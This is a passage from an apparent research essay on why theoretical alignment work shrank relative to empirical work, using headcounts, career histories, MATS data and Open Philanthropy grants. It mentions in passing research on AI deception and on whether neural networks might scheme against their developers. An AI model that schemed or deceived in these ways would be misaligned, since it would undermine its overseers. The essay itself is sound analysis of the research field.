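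The explanation for the fall would change as well. With these ten people, 4.6 per cent of staff at the new organisations would be theorists, slightly more than at the older groups outside the labs, so the new organisations would have almost no effect on the fall. With 370 lab staff, the labs would account for 57 per cent of the smaller fall, and about 310 would be enough to account for half. Growth at the labs could be the main cause only in this test, and only if their staff are counted broadly in 2025 and narrowly in 2022.

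The last row of the table assumes the labs employ some theorists, since Google DeepMind's team still publishes proofs. Five theorists at both dates would be 9 per cent of the labs' safety staff in 2022, a higher share than outside the labs under the strict count. With the labs at 370 safety staff in 2025, their growing share of the field appears to raise the proportion of theorists in it by 0.3 percentage points.

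That result is misleading by itself, because the second term of the formula, the change inside the labs, is now −2.4 points. The labs' theory share fell from 9 to 1.4 per cent entirely because of hiring, as the same five people are still doing theory. Together, the two lab terms account for 49 per cent of the overall fall with 370 staff, and for 23 per cent with 85. This is partly due to an inconsistency, since the calculation counts individual theorists at the labs but uses McAleese's labels for everyone else. A better count of theorists at the AI Security Institute or in universities would shift some of the fall back outside the labs.

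### From 2017 to 2022

A fall of two or three points is small compared with the swing that people in the field describe. Most of that swing probably happened before 2022, as MIRI went from the largest group in a tiny field to one of about twenty.

No dataset records the change directly. Issa Rice's database, AI Watch, has start dates for most of its 9,061 positions but a subject for only 133. A count of theorists in 2017 therefore has to come from descriptions of the main organisations.

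The best description from that time is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on AI Impacts. It lists 7 research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016, working on a technical agenda that placed little emphasis on deep learning. DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical group, with 3 to 4 FTEs, most of whom had just arrived. The post puts OpenAI and Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind, at 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs. These estimates rest on anecdotal information about hiring, but the author made them at the time rather than inferring them from the size of later teams.

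They suggest that the earlier projection of 9 to 15 people at DeepMind by the end of 2017 was too high, unless the team grew several-fold in a year. For the labs together, 5 people is a reasonable low estimate for 2017 and 20 a high one. The calculations below assume that the whole field had 35 people that year, including 10 theorists outside the labs: seven at MIRI and a guess of three elsewhere. For 2022, the calculations use McAleese's list without the "Other" row, because the 2017 total also leaves out most independent researchers. That gives 142 people outside the labs, 12 of them theorists.

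| Case | Lab staff, 2017 | Lab staff, 2022 | Fall in theory share (points) | Lab effect (points) | Change outside the labs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to the lab explanation | 5 | 150 | 24.5 | −7.7 | −16.7 |
| Middle | 10 | 55 | 22.5 | +0.2 | −22.6 |
| Least favourable | 20 | 55 | 22.5 | +11.0 | −33.5 |

The first case uses McAleese's upper bounds for all three labs in 2022 and his best estimates for every other organisation. Growth at the labs then accounts for 32 per cent of the fall in the theory share. In the middle case the labs' weight hardly changes, from 29 to 28 per cent, because Redwood Research, Conjecture and other new groups grew alongside them. In the third case the labs' weight halves, but the theory share still falls.

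The theory share fell about ten times as much from 2017 to 2022 as from 2022 to 2025, though the size of the earlier fall depends heavily on a guess about the number of theorists outside the labs in 2017. The theory share that year would be 20 per cent if there were 7 and 43 per cent if there were 15. In the most favourable case, the labs would then account for between 28 and 37 per cent of the fall.

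These three cases leave out the labs' own theorists. If the labs in the middle case had 3 theorists in 2017 and 5 in 2022, the field's theory share would fall by 28.5 points. The change in the labs' weight would still contribute almost nothing, but the change inside the labs would contribute −5.9 points, or about a fifth of the total. Because the number of lab theorists rises in this example, the labs' contribution again comes from hiring experimentalists.

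Moves between organisations can also change the terms of the formula without changing the field's overall theory share. AI Impacts mentions several key researchers who left MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and another non-profit for DeepMind and OpenAI. If a theorist made that move and kept proving theorems, the labs' weight and theory share would rise and the theory share outside the labs would fall, but the field would have the same number of theorists.

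Relying on a single starting year is risky. In the Kazakhstan study, pooling several years at each end changed the contribution of birthweights from +0.45 to −0.91 per 1,000. Alignment has too few counts to pool, and moving 5 people between the labs and the rest in the 2017 count would change the lab effect by several points.

The results are similar for the whole period from 2017 to 2025. If the labs grew from 10 to 85 people, their share of the field halved, and the composition effect is +3 points against a total fall of 27 points in theorists' share. If the labs grew from 5 to 370, the composition effect is −5 points, or 18 per cent of the fall. If they had stayed at 10 people, the field would have had 529 researchers in 2025, and its 12 theorists would have made up 2.3 per cent of it, compared with 29 per cent in 2017.

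## Whether theorists changed direction

Since 2022, new organisations that hired few theorists have lowered theory's share of alignment work more than the three labs have. But we don't know what happened to the theorists who were already in the field. McAleese counted ten at MIRI in 2022, and his headcount doesn't show whether they later took up experiments, went into policy or stopped working on AI.

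### Following individual researchers

To find out whether theorists changed direction, we have to track individuals. We start with everyone who did theoretical work at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the early labs between about 2017 and 2020, then record each person's employer and main kind of work in every later year. The names should come from documents from those years, because a list of today's theorists would leave out everyone who had quit theory, and a list written from memory would over-represent people who are still prominent.

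Nine of the names in the small sample below come from a page of Rice's AI Watch database that matches researchers to research agendas. They are all five people listed for three agendas at MIRI and FHI, and four of the nine listed for agendas at OpenAI and DeepMind. The sample leaves out the other five because Dario Amodei and Shane Legg had management roles and the remaining three may not have worked mainly on theory.

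The sample also includes Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI research fellow, according to the funding website Manifund, and Owain Evans, the first author of two papers on FHI's list of its key AI safety work. Arb Research lists Hubinger as the leader of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team and Jan Leike as the leader of its scalable alignment team. Evans runs a non-profit, Truthful AI, and studies problems such as deception in AI systems.

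| Researcher | About 2017–2020 | Latest employer found | Main work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, iterated amplification and debate | ARC | Theory |
| Abram Demski | MIRI, embedded agency | Not established | Theory |
| Tom Everitt | DeepMind, causal incentives | Google DeepMind | Theory, with some experiments |
| Owain Evans | FHI, AI safety | Truthful AI | Experiments |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI, research fellow | Anthropic | Experiments |
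| Jan Leike | DeepMind, recursive reward modelling | Anthropic | Experiments |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, embedded agency | MIRI | Public advocacy |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI, ambitious value learning | Not established | Not established |
| Eric Drexler | FHI, comprehensive AI services | Not established | Not established |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI, embedded agency | Not established | Not established |
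| David Krueger | DeepMind, recursive reward modelling | University research group | Not established |

Of the seven people whose current work is known, three do theory, three run experiments and one is a public advocate. The share of the sample that turned to experiments is between 27 per cent, if none of the other four people did, and 64 per cent, if all four did. Hubinger and Evans are in the sample partly because they were easy to trace. Without them, only one of the five people traced runs experiments.

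Even the three experimentalists may not all have changed direction. Leike's earlier method, in which AI systems help people judge the work of more capable systems, already required training models. Hubinger, who moved from MIRI to Anthropic, is the clearest case of a researcher leaving a theoretical organisation to run experiments at a lab.

A larger sample would be better, but switches by early theorists could explain only a small part of today's low theory share. The calculations for 2017 assumed ten theorists outside the labs, in a field of 35 people. Suppose all ten later took up experiments and are still among the 604 people counted in 2025. If they all returned to theory, the field would have 22 theorists instead of 12, or 3.6 per cent instead of 2.0. Their switches would have mattered much more in 2018, when the field was small. The switches may also have had an indirect effect, because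 a theorist who leaves theory stops training other theorists.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI employed most of the theorists in the early counts, so its decisions matter more than any one person's. It was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky, one of its founders, came to think this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main focus.

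In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to what it calls an "engineering-heavy" set of alignment projects. By December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had concluded that this push had largely failed. McAleese therefore oversimplifies by labelling all MIRI staff as agent-foundations researchers. Some of MIRI's later work was also partly empirical. Ryan Kidd, a leader of the training programme MATS, commented on a MATS retrospective and named five people whose "empirical agent foundations" research he would have liked to see continue at MIRI.

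MIRI changed course again in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. In its strategy update, MIRI said it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which made them think dangerous AI might need few further advances.

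Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely AI was to cause a doomsday scenario. MIRI still expected policy work to fail, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

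These reasons do not favour experiments over theory. MIRI thought most of the alignment field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people at their current level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

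One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, saying they thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that they wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. They proposed experiments and theory to support safety standards, with the theory drawing on agent foundations. MIRI chose policy and communication instead.

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy. That December, a member of its communications team replied to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* treats MIRI's technical group as closed in 2024 and lists MIRI with five FTEs in a separate table of advocacy and policy organisations. The group's closure lowers the theory count by ten, even if none of its members started experimenting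 on language models.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was a research group at Oxford University that philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It employed philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and alignment was only one of their subjects.

The Future of Humanity Institute blames its closure on administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. The faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring staff in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a final report in which Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

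Most of this account comes from the institute's side. In a statement quoted in a discussion of *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university calls the closure a difficult decision and praises the institute's contribution. In his report, Sandberg puts some of the responsibility on the institute, which had grown without adapting its relationships with the people around it. Neither side seems to have claimed that theoretical alignment research had failed.

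The hiring freeze may have mattered more for theory than the closure. For four years, FHI couldn't replace theorists who left or hire new ones. McAleese classes the institute as miscellaneous technical research, so he counts none of its people as theorists and his figures can't show this loss. The institute says its former staff will continue to study the same questions elsewhere. Evans now works on language models, but tracing what Armstrong and Drexler did next would take a fuller career history.

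### How the Alignment Research Center took theory out of a lab

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 to work on theory, while the field was moving toward empirical work. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), he wrote that he was ARC's only member for the time being. He hoped to build a small theory team, and later to test its ideas and help companies adopt them.

He told TIME that in his decision to leave OpenAI, "definitely the biggest thing was wanting to return to theoretical research". He had a doctorate in learning theory and considered theory his natural strength. He had spent four years there on empirical work largely because hardly anyone was doing it for alignment and he could help it get started. Several collaborators had left to found Anthropic, which gave him another reason to go. He also thought a little about policy, where he saw value in people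 who were not seen as partisans of the labs.

Christiano's account affects the earlier estimate that he and Geoffrey Irving together made up one or two full-time theorists at OpenAI. If Christiano mainly did empirical work there, that estimate may be too high, and the labs' theory share may have fallen by less than estimated. His case also shows why each researcher needs a yearly record, since a comparison of 2017 with today would miss his work advising the US government on AI safety after he founded ARC. ARC now lists him as its executive director, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, says in its appointment notice that he will join its board.

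Jacob Hilton also moved from experiments to theory. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, he worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on interpretability before joining ARC. His doctorate is in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, so he too was returning to more mathematical work.

ARC also helped to create a much larger empirical organisation, METR, which began inside ARC as ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. By 2025 METR had nearly eight times as many staff as ARC, by McAleese's count. ARC's theory team has since grown to five full-time researchers.

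### Sam Bowman's move to Anthropic

Labs can also grow by hiring researchers who already did empirical work elsewhere. The NYU Alignment Research Group says its members do "empirical work with language models". McAleese lists it as having five FTEs, opening in 2022 and closing in 2024.

According to his personal website, Sam Bowman led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024 and works on technical AI safety at Anthropic. He went on leave from the university in 2022, and he wrote on his university page that he was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic while still advising research at NYU. Because he was doing similar work for two employers, a careless count could include him twice.

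The group doesn't seem to have closed, either. On 30 July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that it had joined a Microsoft programme that tests AI models for weaknesses, and had received a $25,000 gift. The announcement names Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders, although Bowman's site describes his leadership as past. Counting the group as closed in 2024 therefore understates the amount of university research.

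One researcher's new job can look like growth in the field. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman co-supervised, became a professor at George Washington University. McAleese lists Feng's group there as a new organisation, founded in 2024 with three FTEs.

A larger invented example shows how such moves affect the shift-share decomposition. Suppose a field has 40 experimentalists at the labs, and 40 experimentalists and 20 theorists elsewhere. Ten of the outside experimentalists then join the labs and carry on with the same research:

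| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lab weight | 40% | 50% |
| Theory share outside the labs | 33% | 40% |
| Theory share of the field | 20% | 20% |

The formula gives a lab composition effect of −3.7 percentage points, because the labs employ no theorists and now make up more of the field. The change outside the labs is +3.7 points, so the two cancel out, as they should, because nobody's work has changed. Anyone who looked only at the lab term would wrongly conclude that the labs had pulled the field away from theory.

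### MATS and the move to empirical mentors

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. Many alignment researchers start there, so it is a good place to check whether the labs influence people they never employ.

MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues). For the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people applied and the programme made about 120 offers, according to its analysis of admissions (MATS, 2026). MATS used to stand for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", but by 2026 it stood for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

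MATS does not appear to publish a yearly count of theoretical and empirical mentors. Its descriptions of participants' work give some idea of the mix, but they use different categories and can't be combined into a trend:

| Cohort | What MATS reported |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | A third of final projects involved tests or demonstrations of model behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability |
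| Winter 2023–24 | 52% of presentations featured interpretability |
| Summer 2026 | Applicants could choose from five tracks: empirical, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure |

Theory is still an option at MATS, whose *Summer 2026* lists agent foundations among its topics. That year, MATS scored applicants to the empirical track on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Mathematics made up 7 per cent of the total score, and machine learning and software engineering together 28 per cent.

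Kidd gives the best account of the change in mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that the field should give more status to people who start organisations and training programmes. A commenter replied that the quality of MATS participants had been falling, and that by the end of the programme half of them could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival.

Kidd disagreed. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and measures of participants' technical ability had risen. He thought the commenter was really seeing "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical AI safety mentors and research agendas". Participants spent more time on machine learning experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier, which he considered an improvement.

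The commenter blamed the job market, arguing that the best-funded organisations want machine learning researchers and that industry jobs in the field are among the best paid and most prestigious. MATS therefore recruits mentors who want technical skill, those mentors' ratings go up, and graduates take industry jobs. The commenter also pointed out that a falling acceptance rate doesn't show that participants are better suited to alignment research. Kidd replied that he had never meant the rates to settle the matter by themselves and liked to give the full picture. He did not answer the claim about well-paid jobs.

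Another critic in the same discussion wrote that MATS had removed nearly all its mentors who worked on real alignment problems and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. The comment doesn't name any of the mentors, and work on "real problems" need not be theoretical. The theory share of mentors could also have fallen because MATS grew, without anyone being removed. If 4 of the 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24 taught theory, all 4 stayed and no other theorists joined, their share would have dropped from 20 per cent to 4 per cent by 2026, when MATS had about 100 mentors. But MATS does choose its mentors, and it accepted 27 per cent of those who applied for the winter of 2026, compared with all of them for the summer of 2022.

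Later evidence from MATS doesn't fully support either side. Mentors' average ratings of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, neither rising steadily, as Kidd had said, nor showing the fall in quality his critic described. In three cohorts, an admitted applicant had roughly a 70 to 78 per cent chance of having scored higher on a coding test than a rejected one. But the scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the people who got in. MATS therefore seems to have selected for coding skill beyond what its mentors found useful, though this doesn't show that the labs were the reason.

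### Where MATS participants go next

Jobs at the three labs are more likely to have influenced MATS participants' choices if many participants went on to work there. In an early survey of people who finished the program before the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29 per cent were doing independent research. Three people said they worked on making AI more capable. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, though one of the two also worked on alignment.

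Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had trained 446 people. About 80 per cent of former participants worked directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent had co-founded an organisation in the field. These figures don't show how many worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, did cover work at "frontier labs", the companies with the most advanced models, and got 123 replies. MATS's table of the results shows between 50 and 100 per cent of each cohort working at one. But the analysis doesn't clearly define the term, and for one cohort of 18 people it lists everyone at a frontier lab and 94 per cent at an AI safety organisation. Engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to answer. The figures therefore can't be used as the share of MATS graduates who work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

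There are other signs that employers influence the training. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the skills they needed, to prepare candidates better. Staff at all three labs also mentor at MATS, so they can steer newcomers towards their own kinds of research before anyone applies for a job. Kidd reports that the number of people in research jobs has grown by about 25 per cent a year, while applications from mentors have grown by 50 per cent and those from participants even faster. When there are more newcomers than jobs, newcomers have a good reason to learn what employers want.

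Employers other than the three labs also want experimentalists. Most of the organisations that MATS lists as employers of its mentors are outside the labs, and they include experimental groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. So a newcomer might learn to run experiments even if none of the three labs was hiring.

### Why headcounts could miss the pull of lab jobs

Suppose a student who would have become a theorist learns to train language models in the hope of joining Anthropic. Anthropic turns her down, and she joins METR. In a headcount, she is one more experimentalist outside the labs, although she changed direction because she wanted a lab job. Her change would therefore be attributed to new organisations in the decomposition, which would understate the labs' role.

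A few such people would be enough to change the result. Theorists made up 5.4 per cent of researchers outside the labs in 2022. At that rate there would have been 28 in 2025, 16 more than in the strict count. If half of those missing 16 chose experiments because of the labs and then worked somewhere else, they would account for 1.3 points of the 2.35-point fall in the theory share, more than half of it, but the formula would still show the labs raising the share by 0.2 points.

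The number eight is only an illustration. Other people might have chosen experiments even if the labs had offered no jobs, or might never have entered alignment without them. A student who entered only because of those jobs adds an experimentalist to the field without reducing the number of theorists.

### Separating the pull of jobs from a change of mind

Asking people why they left theory is useful, but they may remember the reasons that make most sense to them now. Dated applications, publications and private plans are better evidence. The two explanations also predict different patterns:

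| Evidence | If lab jobs drew people away | If people lost confidence in theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a researcher stopped doing theory | Mostly around the time of applying to a lab | Often before looking for a new job |
| Researchers who refuse to work at a lab | More of them stay in theory | They leave theory at a similar rate |
| Applications for theory training | Fall as the labs hire more | Fall after theoretical projects disappoint |
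| A theory job with similar pay and security | Attracts many experimentalists | Attracts few |

None of these would be conclusive alone. Someone can start to doubt theory because a lab offers an exciting alternative, and people who refuse to work at labs may have had different opinions about theory to begin with.

Hiring at ARC could partly test the effect of pay. ARC advertises salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most researchers and expects to invite a third to a half of its visiting researchers to stay full-time. The choices of strong candidates with offers from both ARC and a lab would show whether they still preferred experiments when theory also paid well. The total number of applications would be weaker evidence, because many applicants might have no lab offer to turn down.

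MATS could do a larger study with records it already holds. It has analyzed applications from five cohorts and can identify people who applied more than once. It could classify the mentors each person chose, count how many people switched from theory to experiments between applications, and check whether those who switched had applied to the labs in the meantime.

The same records could show whether the change came from applicants or from MATS. If theory mentors had more good applicants than they could take, a shortage of theory places would explain part of the shift. If theory mentors struggled to fill their places while empirical mentors turned people away, newcomers would have been choosing experiments themselves. MATS would still need to ask those newcomers whether they chose experiments to get a job at a lab or because they believed experiments were the better way to make AI safe.

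## Whether funders changed direction

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay their safety teams out of company budgets, so they could hire more empirical researchers without changing how charitable foundations divide their grants. If theory's share of those grants also fell, the labs' hiring can't be the only cause of the swing to empirical work.

Company and charitable money do mix a little. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. The two will probably mix more soon. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs have no lasting advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that independent teams should explore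 conceptual and theoretical ideas. If the foundation follows that advice, theory will receive a larger share of grants because of a lab's wealth.

Theory's share of grants could fall for several reasons:

| What happened | Money offered for theory | Money for experiments | Applications from theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders withdrew from theory | Falls | May or may not grow | Continue, but funders reject more of them |
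| Funders added empirical work | Stays level | Grows | Little change |
| Theorists didn't apply | Stays level, partly unspent | May or may not grow | Few good ones |

A funder has withdrawn from theory only if it offers less money for theory than before. Theory's share also falls when a funder adds money for experiments and leaves its theory funding unchanged, just as it did in the toy field when companies hired experimentalists.

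### Sorting the grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose own foundation, Good Ventures, lists many of the same grants. Open Philanthropy's grants database is public, so anyone can repeat our test. We use each technical alignment grant's recipient and purpose to decide whether it paid for theory. We spread multi-year grants evenly over their terms, because a three-year grant from late 2017 mostly paid for work after 2017, and then compare the yearly averages for 2017–2019 and 2023–2026.

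A recipient's name alone can be misleading about what a grant funded. In June 2018 MIRI received $150,000 to help programmers retrain for careers in AI risk, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018). Open Philanthropy also sent $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts for work on strategic questions. Neither grant paid for mathematical proofs. The stated purpose can be just as unhelpful, since many of the largest grants are for "general support", and to tell what those funded we have to know what the recipient was doing at the time.

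*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), an outsider's classification of the database, sorts grants into clusters, one of them theory. The sorting took a few hours, relied mostly on the grants' names, and came with a warning that there were definitely errors. The analysis found that evaluations received 68 per cent of the $28 million awarded for technical safety in 2024, largely because of a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Funding for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. A fall in theory grants over those years could therefore reflect a general cut rather than a judgement on theory.

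### Theory grants in the two periods

In the early period, the large theory grants went to MIRI, which received $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*) and then $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). In the later period, ARC received $1.25 million over two years (Good Ventures, *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*). Good Ventures also lists $1.65 million over three years for the University of Texas at Austin, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses complexity theory to study AI safety.

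The calculation below is new. It assumes that grants were paid in equal monthly amounts from the month of the award, and that the Texas grant started in January 2025.

| Recipient | Award | Whole grant | Part for 2017–2019 | Part for 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75m | $2.81m | – |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2.65m | $1.22m | – |
| ARC | November 2022 | $1.25m | – | $1.15m |
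| University of Texas at Austin | January 2025 (assumed) | $1.65m | – | $1.10m |
| Total | | | $4.03m | $2.25m |
| Average per year | | | $1.34m | $0.56m |

On these figures, funding for theory fell by 58 per cent, but the result depends on some doubtful classifications. One concerns Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory and also runs experiments. It received $1.56 million in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). If we count all of that as theory and assume Timaeus spends it by the end of 2026, the later average rises to $0.95 million and the fall shrinks to 29 per cent.

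Some of MIRI's grants may also have paid for work other than theory, because its main effort from 2017 was the "engineering-heavy" research described earlier. If only half the money went to theory, the early average is $0.67 million, and theory funding then fell by only 16 per cent, or rose by 42 per cent if we include Timaeus. On the other hand, ARC housed the testing group that became METR, so some of ARC's grant may have paid for experiments. Open Philanthropy lists only one other grant to ARC, for $265,000.

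The choice of periods also leaves out a peak in theory funding. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million, nearly twice what the table shows for theory in all of 2017–2019. If that grant ran for two years, as the previous one did, it falls entirely between the two periods. Theory funding would then have averaged about $3.5 million a year in 2020–2022, so it rose steeply before it fell.

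The funder was adding empirical work before that peak had passed. In April 2022 it committed $16.6 million to alignment projects on deep learning systems, many of them in interpretability, as Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes. The largest technical grant found for the later period is $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a non-profit that mostly does experimental research, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant also covers a governance team and training programmes, but the $12.7 million that falls before the end of 2026 is more than five times the table's four-year total for theory.

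We can only roughly estimate theory's share of the funder's technical grants. Payments to ARC for 2024 came to about $0.5 million, or 2 per cent of the $28 million awarded that year. Nobody appears to have published a similar total for 2017–2019, so we don't know how far the share fell.

### Early doubts about MIRI

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's theoretical work from the start. Before making its first large grant to MIRI in 2016, it asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review five results that MIRI had chosen as its best recent work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

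Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety, and they agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress.

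Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, and it valued researchers who looked for ways standard approaches could fail. It also expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy might support.

The much larger grant of 2017 followed a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a respected machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical overall, but thought there was now a better case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable. A committee set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants, and Open Philanthropy said its view of the pros and cons had changed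 little.

The money grew for four years while the doubts remained, so it is hard to blame them for the later fall. MIRI's turn to policy explains part of the fall, because a funder that still liked agent foundations would have found fewer people there to fund. The end of a series of grants is also weak evidence of a funder's view of research methods, since Open Philanthropy gave a final "exit grant" of $1.9 million to the Center for AI Safety, which isn't a theory group.

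The funder could still have moved away from theory because forecasts changed. By 2025 it was writing that many AI researchers expected human-level AI within a decade. Its advisers had thought MIRI's work would be least useful in a similar case, so the funder would now have reason to give theory less money even if its opinion of theory had not changed.

The labs and Open Philanthropy, their largest outside counterpart, have separate budgets but have partly relied on the same people's judgement, which limits how well grants work as a separate test. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's four advisers, later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy shared its advisers' intuition that safety research is most promising when it is closely tied to work on the most capable systems. Another adviser, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

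### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is the clearest recent statement of the funder's priorities. It offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research and describes 21 research areas. Eight are starred, meaning the funder was especially eager to support them, and three have a dagger, meaning proposals would face a high bar.

Two areas are mainly theoretical, and one of those has a star. Its aim is to estimate the probability of bad behaviour that is too rare to find by testing. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion prompts, a million tests will almost certainly miss it. Researchers try to calculate the probability from the model's internal activations, building on work by Gabriel Wu and ARC's Jacob Hilton. In its guide to the 21 areas, Coefficient Giving calls this one of its favourite topics for people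 with strong theoretical backgrounds.

The other area, which has no mark, is the theory of why neural networks learn some behaviours more readily than others, including whether they are likely to scheme against their developers. Coefficient Giving says it is more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments than with mathematics, except for questions that would require searching every possible input or output. It expects theory to become more necessary as AI advances, because that search will get harder and people may have reason to distrust what the systems tell them. Applicants must check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims.

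Research on the nature of agency, the closest match to MIRI's old programme, comes under an area marked with a dagger. The guide says this kind of work "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Coefficient Giving adds that it may not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. But it gives the same warning, in almost the same words, about designing more transparent AI models, which involves building and testing them, so the high bar also applies to some empirical work.

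The call doesn't divide the $40 million between areas. An equal split among the 21 would have given the two theoretical areas $3.8 million in total, though the stars suggest that experiments got more. Adding that $3.8 million to the earlier table would raise theory money in 2023–2026 to $1.5 million a year, above the $1.34 million for 2017–2019, provided the recipients spend it by the end of 2026 and the Texas grant wasn't part of the call. A few medium-sized theory grants missing from the table could erase the whole fall. The 226 public grants that the *Bulletin* counts for 2025 are a place to start looking for them.

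### Whether theorists applied

There is some evidence that the funder struggled to find good projects. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding. He added that the team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He was writing about technical safety in general, so the shortage of projects may have been no worse for theory than for other work.

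Theorists who did get money then had to recruit. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on the subject, and invited applications for more doctoral places and a postdoctoral job. This shows that a theory group had places to fill, but not that candidates were scarce.

Lack of money probably wasn't the main obstacle by 2025. In 2016 the funder thought $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each. At that rate, the 14 extra theorists needed to keep theory at its 2022 share of the field would have cost $3.5 million to $5.3 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety in 2025, which came to about $400 million according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Either the funder didn't want that much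 more theory or it couldn't find 14 theorists it trusted.

Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding, and asked every applicant for a 300-word expression of interest. Those forms would help show how many theorists applied and whether Open Philanthropy rejected them more often than experimentalists. Without the forms, the most likely reading of the grants is that it greatly expanded its funding for empirical work, while its funding for theory rose and fell with its grants to one large recipient. It may also have partly withdrawn from agent foundations after 2022, but it was still inviting theorists to apply in 2025.

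### Two smaller funds

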